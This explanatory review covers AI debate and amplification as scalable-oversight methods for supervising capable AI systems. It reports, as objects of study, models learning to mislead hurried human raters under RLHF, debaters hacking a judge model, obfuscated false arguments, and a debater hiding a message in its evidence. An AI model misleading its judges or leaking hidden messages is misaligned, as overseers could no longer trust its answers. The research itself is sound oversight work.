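# Open questions in getting reliable human and machine judgments from AI debate protocols

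## What are the parts of an AI debate, and who judges it?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI model, decides who won. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first described it as a way to train AI systems to be honest. Researchers have since run debates with human and AI judges, rewarded models for winning, and combined debate with other ways of reaching a verdict. They do not yet know which combination gives the most reliable verdicts.

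### Why ratings are not enough

Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the original model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones; otherwise, it rewards answers that merely look good.

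In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this failure in an ordinary training set-up. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score it earns in training. RLHF directly optimizes only the score. In the tests, people had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten to check a program. RLHF raised the share of answers people approved of by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. In one of the story experiments, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

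More time does not always make human ratings reliable. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not follow the science has no good way to tell whether the report is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" and finds unresolved problems in all the leading methods of training for it, including scalable oversight. Ratings can also be unreliable when raters have the expertise they need. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the least consistent raters from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgment of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

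Replacing the people with a model lowers the cost but doesn't make answers easier to judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges a single answer, and its judgment is used as the reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an early version matched human-labelled training on summaries and dialogue, but the outcome depends on what the labelling model learned in its own training. If that model misses a flaw in an answer, it rewards the flawed answer, just as a hurried person would.

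### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues start with tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but they can judge the result. In still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its objection might also be flawed and need an objection of its own. Continuing this series of objections to its end produces a debate.

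Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The debate is zero-sum. One suggested instruction to the judge is to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing". A debater may also win by showing that the question is too hard to settle.

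AI debate relies on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training debaters to win should also train them to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as something to test in each setting, since it depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. Their complexity results show only how much a limited judge could gain from ideal debaters.

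### One question, judged three ways

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped here. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice knows of no reply that would change the judge's mind again, she resigns and the verdict is Bali.

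The debaters never discuss beaches or the weather in February. Alice could not have won by switching to Hawaii, because a debater who changes answers admits defeat, and she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The full case for Bali consists of every relevant point and counterpoint, far too many for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single path through them. If two able opponents chose that path, its outcome is evidence about the points they left out, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which opening move was better.

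Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and chance decides whether it is the right one. If Bob were removed and Alice were assigned Alaska, she would bring up the passport but not the expedited service, and the judge would book a flight to Anchorage. The judge could question her, but would have to think of the right question. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also judges one system without hearing from an opponent. It is harsher than RLHF in one respect, since a trained assistant may well be right more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the system chooses the answer it defends. If Alice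 thought Bali was best, she would then argue for Bali and serve the judge well, but if she were mistaken, there would be no opponent to point out the error.

A judge with no help might pick Bali because it sounds warmer, and be right without having thought about the passport. Someone guessing between two options is right half the time, so a single correct verdict is no evidence that the judge's method works. Even so, the unaided judge is a more demanding comparison for debate than consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 is probably easy to beat because its expert argues for the wrong answer half the time.

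### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game on images because the language models of 2018 were too weak to debate in words. They trained a small classifier to recognise digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only a few pixels of each image. This classifier was the judge, and two search programs were the debaters. Both programs had access to the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge.

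The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random. After a debate over six pixels, it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images, counting an image only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies about it. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

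The result was encouraging, but the experiment was very different from the holiday debate because a revealed pixel is always true, while a sentence can be false. The experiment also compared debate with randomly chosen pixels, and a single honest helper choosing the most informative pixels might also have done well.

### Debaters and judges today

Many recent experiments give the two debaters different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes an answer and argues for it, while a critic reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

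Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The critic had at most 150 words. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, which the researchers did not update while training the debaters. It voted eight times on each answer, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge had to rule on the final answer alone, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

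Two of their transcripts show what a critic can contribute. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The proposer counted the possible leftovers among letters 1 to 7, found 2 to the power 7, or 128, and assumed that letter 9 would come next. But letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can be typed at any of k + 1 points in the order or be finished already, so the total is 704. This game had no critic, and the proposer, well into its training, had learned to win verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors (judge hacking). The judge retraced the argument step by step and accepted 128.

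The other game had a critic. The proposer claimed a minimum value for an algebraic expression, but no positive numbers produce that value. The critic identified the faulty step in fewer than 100 words. A cubic equation had to have three positive roots, but at the claimed minimum it had only one real root. The judge ruled against the proposer. The two games used different problems, so they illustrate how a critique can work but don't show how often it does.

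Researchers make the judge weaker than the debaters by using a less capable model, as here, or by withholding evidence, which creates an information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues withheld evidence from human judges. The debaters had read a short story, but the judges saw only the arguments and up to 250 characters of quotations per debater per turn. Debate can then help just by revealing evidence, whereas if the judge already has all the evidence, it has to improve the judge's reasoning.

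### Four components and a way to chain them

Researchers combine debate with three other components. Amplification strengthens a judge with AI helpers that answer sub-questions or point out flaws. Human annotation is verdicts or ratings from people, which can be used to settle a question or to train or check a model. A learned judge is an AI model that gives verdicts in place of a person, either from instructions alone or after training on labelled examples.

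Human and AI judgments can also be combined without debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI model check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The model was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of the people was right on 80.6%. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the evidence the model had found.

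Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used human verdicts to train an AI judge, then used that judge to train a debater. The verdicts came from earlier experiments in which people judged debates and consultancies about short stories. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and it needed the training because it had previously agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time. The debater was a much smaller model that debated against itself. It produced alternative speeches for a given side of a question, and the training made it favour those that would leave the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. This training did not use the correct answers. Afterwards the judge was right about 4 percentage points more often.

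The trained debaters could also argue over new questions in front of people, whose better-informed verdicts would then help train the next judge. Debate would then serve as a kind of amplification for the human annotators. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, because people lack the time to judge every debate. They also suggested checking the model by showing the same debates to it and to a person.

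*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a chain like this can fail: people may misjudge reality, and the model may mispredict people's verdicts. Suppose people decide 85 of 100 debates correctly and the model reproduces their verdict in 90 of 100. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model is right in about 78 debates. Buhl and colleagues worry less about such random mistakes, which should average out over a long training run, than about systematic ones, such as a bias toward a certain style of argument.

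### Two uses of a verdict

A verdict can inform an immediate decision. For example, two systems might debate whether a program is safe to run, and a person then uses the verdict to help decide whether to run it. The main concern is whether that particular verdict is right. If it looks doubtful, the person can ask for another round or put off the decision.

In debate training, by contrast, the verdict is the debaters' reward. Training uses a great many verdicts, most of which no person reads, and produces a changed model. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, this model can give its answer without debating. According to Elasky and colleagues, accepting a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. When a verdict is used to make a decision, neither mistake is always worse, since turning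 down a sound medical treatment can do as much harm as approving a bad one. Training also changes the arguments that reach the judge, so a judge who did well on debaters that had never trained against it may do worse on debaters that have.

### How to measure reliability

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. A careful judge accepts 65 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. A lazy judge accepts all 100.

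| Measure | Meaning | Careful judge | Lazy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | 80% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | 50% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | Share of correct answers that the judge rejects | 7% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores for correct and for wrong answers | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation | Agreement between verdicts and truth, from −1 to 1 | 0.49 | 0 (by convention) |

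The lazy judge reads nothing, yet its accuracy is within ten points of the careful judge's. Macro-F1 corrects for this. The F1 score for a class (here, correct answers or wrong ones) is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). For correct answers, the careful judge has 65 hits, 5 misses and 15 false alarms, so its score is 130/150, or 0.87. For wrong answers, its score is 30/50, or 0.60. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict. Elasky and colleagues chose it because judges in consultancy tend to agree with whoever is speaking.

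The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts: correct answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and correct answers rejected (FN). It equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues track the coefficient during training and treat a drop as the sign that the debaters are exploiting the judge.

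Many judges give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a judge is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% turn out to be correct about 80% of the time. Good calibration lets a user hold back when the judge is unsure, and it makes the judge's confidence suitable for use as a reward. To encourage calibration, Michael and colleagues scored their human judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The logarithmic score gives judges a reason to report their real confidence. Ignoring the penalty for rounds, a judge who is really 70% sure scores −0.88 on average by reporting 70%, but −1.10 by reporting 90%.

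To tell whether training has improved the model, we need the accuracy of the proposer's answers, meaning the share that are correct regardless of the judge's verdict. None of these figures measures that. Answer accuracy can change separately from judge accuracy. For instance, if a proposer becomes easier to judge but no better at answering, judge accuracy can rise while answer accuracy stays the same.

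Researchers often report a gain in this accuracy as the share of a performance gap recovered. Kenton and colleagues trained one model by RLAIF, one by debate and one on rewards from an automatic answer checker, which served as an approximate ceiling. At their best, the three reached 72.6%, 74.7% and 77.3% on problems held back from training. Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or about 45% of the gap. The percentage sounds large because the gap is small, so reports should give the points as well. Like the other measures, this one requires an answer key, which is why the experiments rely so heavily on mathematics, code and reading tests.

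## What do the proofs about debate assume about the judge?

A proof about debate doesn't need questions with known answers, as an experiment does, but it has to start from assumptions about the judge, the debaters and the form of the question. The proofs all develop the idea that a weak judge can settle a large dispute by checking one small part of it, as long as the debaters lead the judge to the right part.

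### A disputed total

A charity keeps a ledger of 1,024 entries, with a receipt for each. Alice claims that the entries add up to $84,300, and Bob disputes it. The judge has time to look at one receipt.

Alice first has to give a total for each half of the ledger. She claims $41,900 for the first 512 entries and $42,400 for the other 512, and the judge confirms that these add up to $84,300. The true total is $84,210, so at least one of her figures is false. Bob has added up the entries himself and knows the second half comes to $42,310, so he picks it. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, Bob picks the group with the false total, and so on. Ten halvings take the dispute from 1,024 entries to one. Alice has to claim that this entry is $140, but the receipt shows $50, so the judge rules for Bob.

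If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true figures at every split, and any entry Bob led the judge to would have matched its receipt. A ledger of a million entries needs only 20 halvings. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers up to an enormous limit, where the judge does a series of small sums and finally tests whether one number is prime.

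The procedure is easy for the judge but hard for Bob, who must know at each split which half is wrong. If there is one false entry and he can only guess, his chance of reaching it is 1 in 1,024. The judge has to read the last receipt correctly, and the debaters choose which receipt that is. Suppose the judge always misreads the same ten receipts. The judge would misread a randomly picked receipt about 1% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knew about the ten could lead every debate to one of them and defeat an honest Alice.

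### Perfect debaters and a perfect judge

To turn the idea into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class called P. If one AI system proposes a solution and H only checks it, the class grows to NP, which includes puzzles such as sudoku that are hard to solve but easy to check. If two debaters take turns, and the number of turns may also grow polynomially, H can settle every question q of the form

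∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer x₂, and so on, until H accepts. These questions make up PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is usually written DEBATE = PSPACE. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the number of turns is limited, and the question of what state a deterministic simulation is in after exponentially many steps.

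The theorem assumes a judge that never makes a mistake, debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a question whose answer follows from formal rules. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy because they do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When human judgment is part of the question

Whether a contract is sound depends on how people would read its clauses, and nobody can write that down as a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without showing how it reached the answer. The task is a procedure, M, which may be a list of instructions in plain language and may consult the oracle many times. The right answer is defined as the one M would reach if people answered all of those questions.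 The aim is to find that answer while asking people only a few of them.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of any true statement in PSPACE. However, the checker needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and the theorem fails once the computation consults a black box. Debate uses two competing provers to make up for this.

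Debates of this kind are "doubly efficient" because they limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. In the version with cross-examination, debater A writes out every step of M, debater B names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, Alice would write out all 1,023 partial sums at once and Bob would name one. If M takes T steps and each question to the oracle has length l, the honest debater's work is of order T log T, which is little more than doing the task, and the judge's work is of order l log T. The number of questions put to people is constant, so human raters would read a fixed number of sentences from a contract of any length. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

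People often disagree, so a further theorem lets the oracle answer each question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes". Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out one study and states that 3/4 of people would find a serious flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at that study alone. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise, B wins.

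This theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz. For any two oracles O and O′,

|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question

If people's chance of saying "yes" shifts by one percentage point on some questions, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than K percentage points. A conclusion that depends on 1,000 separate judgments all being right can have a K of about 1,000. The number of questions put to people grows with K². A debater with a true claim then wins at least 3/5 of the time, and a debater with a false one wins at most 2/5 of the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated debates widens the difference.

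The number of questions can be constant and still be large. The protocol sets d = 150K, rejects A's figure if it differs from the raters' figure by 1/(4d) or more, and has the judge collect 192 d² log 100 answers. Even with K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600 and the judge must collect about 20 million answers to the same question. Constants in a proof are often looser than they need to be, but any poll accurate to 1/600 takes hundreds of thousands of answers.

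The only human error this theorem allows is random disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is consistently wrong about some questions, like the judge who always misreads the same ten receipts. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that a debater can write out the whole argument in a form people could check.

### How little the judge has to read

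Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge must look at. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the question and the transcript together, and still reach the right verdict every time.

Their method again has one debater show all the work. Alice writes down the output of every gate, or elementary logical step, in a circuit that computes the answer. Bob writes down the number of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this gives

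DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

or about 23 bits for a million gates. If the answer depends on every one of the question's n bits, no judge can manage with fewer than log₂ n. The main theorem states that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed table of advice for each length of question. So any question that debate can settle efficiently, it can settle with very little reading.

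Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge needs at least around 20 queries for a question of a million bits. If checking the debate takes a circuit of n² gates, where n is the question's length in bits, their construction needs about 43 queries, which is still very few. But a bit holds much less than a sentence, and a person may need a lot of background to understand one sentence of an argument. The theorem also goes back to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors, and it leaves open how much effort it takes to consult human judgment.

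### Errors that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited time and ability. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this affects debates between people. The debaters argued in front of human judges, often about physics problems such as the motion of a ball on a string. As in the ledger, a debater broke an answer into subclaims and the debate continued on one of them. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules several times to stop evasive answers, ambiguous wording and other tricks, but then they met a problem they could not fix, the obfuscated argument. This is a long false argument whose error neither side can find with reasonable effort.

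A dishonest debater can defend a false answer by first finding a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, using a further subclaim. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or can draw on a large stock of plausible false claims. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which step to attack.

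A simple case uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but identifying the false one would be a step towards factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. They worried more about the physics arguments because those looked like honest ones.

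A true argument can be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then reply to the honest debater that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether or not there is one, the judge hears one side say that each step is probably fine and the other say that at least one is not. One pair of honest physics arguments ran to about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim.

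Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. Limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the set of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check. Doubly-efficient debate stays within that limit by making the debater write everything out. An expert's reasons for believing something may not fit into such a proof, since they can rest on experience that no short chain of steps captures.

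### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, first circulated in 2025, lets the second debater admit to not knowing where the error is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the current version, which runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
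2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the last level, the human judge answers the remaining claim, and the rules compare this answer with Bob's probability for it.

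Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to find the false one. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick a subclaim on which he is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 10 points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing.

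Bob could say the same about an honest argument with ten true subclaims, and Alice would again gain very little. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if flipping each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε, independently or not, flips the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

If 60 of 90 studies find a drug effective, overturning the claim that most do takes 15 flips among the 60. If those 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 studies flips with probability 1/4, and the majority is certain to disappear. That certainty, a probability of 1, is four times the probability that any given study flips, so the step has ρ = 4. A step that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has ρ = q, because a single flip is enough to overturn it. The ledger is made of steps like this. Each total depends on both halves, so ρ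 = 2, and over ten levels the factor grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If Bob cannot add up the entries himself, prover-estimator debate saves nothing over going through the receipts.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice whose argument is stable and has d levels below the original claim can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/256, so the training signal is weak. Only the guarantee for an honest Alice requires stability. Bob can defeat an unstable argument whether it is true or false, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

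In the theorem, the judge's answer at the last level counts as the truth. The honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend. Bob may need far more computation than Alice, since the bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, that factor is over a billion. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but he would still have to be found by training. The result holds on average over questions and applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob then finds a nearly best reply.

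An earlier preprint had a mistake in the main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who have since joined as authors, found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

### Sampling instead of estimating

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of questions with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob may object that her conclusion depends too delicately on those answers, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it, until the human judge checks the last one.

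In the drug example, Bob picks at random one of the 60 studies that Alice counts in favour. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a wrong one. If she claimed only 46 of the 90, a single bad study could overturn the result, and Bob would object. For more complicated arguments, he works out how likely he should be to pick each subclaim by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Its solution is called the fractional block sensitivity and is equivalent to the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

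Bob has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaim is false. A false answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, and this guarantee holds for every question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither has to adapt to the other. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/64 in each debate, so he needs about 290 debates to catch it with 99% probability. A full check would cover 90³ = 729,000 claims.

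Repeating the debate makes the assumption of an exact judge more demanding. Suppose the judge misreads 1% of final claims at random. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 290 debates about 95% of the time, so one loss would no longer prove that she lied. The judge would have to compare loss rates, which would be about 1% for an honest Alice and 2.5% for a liar who does just well enough to meet the bound. Telling these rates apart would take well over a thousand debates.

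Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol must ask the oracle on the order of ρ^d questions to find a false claim. This limit applies only when human judgment is treated as a black box, so a protocol that beats it would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

Some stable questions may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They instead use a single untrusted prover and assume that the procedure's result would stay the same if a share ε of the oracle's answers were wrong, which lets the judge rely on spot checks. Their version with the fewest checks guards only against provers with limited computing power. It needs on the order of 1/ε checks, or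 around 100 if the result would stay the same with 1% of the answers wrong.

This is the only result here that allows people to give wrong answers, as long as only a small share are wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest creating this tolerance by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help with careless slips, but not with a misconception that most of the people share. The method also needs a complete description of the procedure in advance, whereas in Li and colleagues' debates Alice can develop the argument during the debate. It would not help with the ledger, where one false entry changes the total.

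### Right verdicts with a hidden message

A theorem about a debate's verdict does not limit what else a debater can do with its arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) imagines a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, even though nobody had asked about the cause.

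The analysis of hidden messages uses doubly-efficient debate with a random oracle. At each step, the debater honestly estimates the required probability, then adds or subtracts a small amount Δ depending on the hidden message. If M is K-Lipschitz, Δ is below 1/(16d) and an honest opponent tests every reported probability, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that M outputs yes. Over T steps, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the whole message has leaked. This leakage bound assumes that the message is uncertain beforehand and that no step has a nearly certain outcome.

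Under these conditions the leak is slow. With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. A debater who chooses among whole pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example, has much more freedom than one who nudges probabilities, but the theorem does not measure that freedom. As a partial remedy, which requires more work from the judge, Holland and colleagues let the opponent add up the deviations over the last W steps. A debater with a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more then has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time.

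| Result | Judge's errors | Players | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATE = PSPACE | None | Unlimited computing power, perfect play | Formally defined, within PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Random disagreement only | Honest side does little more than the task itself; opponent unlimited | Has an argument that a debater can write out in full; small K if answers are random |
| Debate query complexity | None | Unlimited computing power, perfect play | A fixed yes-or-no function |
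| Prover-estimator debate | None on the last claim | Alice commits first and Bob replies almost as well as possible | Has a stable argument; guarantee on average |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | None on the last claim | Honest Alice can answer her subclaims; Bob can measure sensitivity | Has a stable argument; guarantee for each question |
| Single-prover proofs for robust tasks | Harmless if few | One prover, honest or not | A fixed procedure that tolerates some wrong answers |
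| Hidden-message result | Random disagreement only | Slightly biased debater, honest opponent | As in doubly-efficient debate with random answers |

### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate to see whether they would learn the behaviour the theory predicts. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. One copy of a model was the prover and another was the estimator. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

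The models learned very little. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its probabilities did not become reliably better calibrated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50% although it could see the passage.

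Guan and Hou match these failures to the theory's assumptions. The arguments were unstable because the subclaims drifted off topic. The players did not come close to best replies, and the judge's answers were noisy, so rewards were only weakly connected to the truth. They think the mismatch is structural and would persist at larger scale, but their experiment cannot establish this. They updated the prover only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels, whereas the protocol rewards it for limiting the prover's gains. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation.

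The theorem applies to debaters who have already found good strategies, and the models in the experiment never came close to finding any. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard the game is to learn than about the outcome when both debaters play well. Guan and Hou propose starting with final claims that a program can check, then training the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and testing hidden flaws only once both players are learning.

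## How does amplification differ from debate, and can the two be combined?

Guan and Hou's debaters gave the judge little useful information because neither debated well. In amplification, which has no opposing debaters, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI helpers answer those, and the person combines their answers.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this division of labour into a way of training models. Call the person H and the model X. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the team made up of H and several copies of X. Four processes run at the same time:

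1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H asks a subquestion, reads X's answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer. A program records each step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with X on many more questions.
4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without splitting anything.

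X begins by answering at random, so the team only does well on questions that H can answer alone. X learns those answers by imitating the team. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers in turn, and so on, with the team always a little ahead of X. Nobody supplies correct answers or a reward, so the only standard for a good answer comes from how H chooses subquestions and combines the results.

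In the first experiments, a hand-written program took the place of a person as H on five puzzles. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the task is to find where an item will be after up to 63 moves. The program could look up a single move. To find an item's position after 12 moves, it asked X where the item would be after 6, then where an item starting from there would be after 6 more. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

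X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle. Learning to split a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than learning to solve it, provided someone knows how to split it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles give no evidence about whether people can split real problems this way.

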